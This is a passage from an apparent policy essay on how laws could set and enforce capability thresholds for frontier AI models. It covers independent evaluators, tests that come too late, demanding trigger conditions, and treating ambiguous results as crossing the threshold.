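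Companies have already struggled to apply their own triggers. Anthropic found that its thresholds for biological weapons were ambiguous, and OpenAI had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. Each company also decided whether its own models had crossed a threshold, even though it would have lost money if they had. A law could give that decision to an independent evaluator and prevent a developer from changing a threshold as a model approaches it.

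A trigger can also come too late. If the law requires a test only before release, the developer may already have used the model internally for months. The condition may also be too demanding. The trigger in Anthropic's October draft required an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage, so the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have met it. A list of known dangers can't include one that nobody has thought of, so the law also needs a general duty to report surprising behaviour.

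Many test results will fall between a clear pass and a clear failure, so the law has to specify how to treat them. In 2025 Anthropic treated an uncertain result as if its model had crossed the threshold, and added the safeguards. A law could make this the default by applying the stricter duty unless the developer shows that its model lacks the capability. Developers would pay for some unnecessary precautions, but they would also have a reason to pay for better tests.
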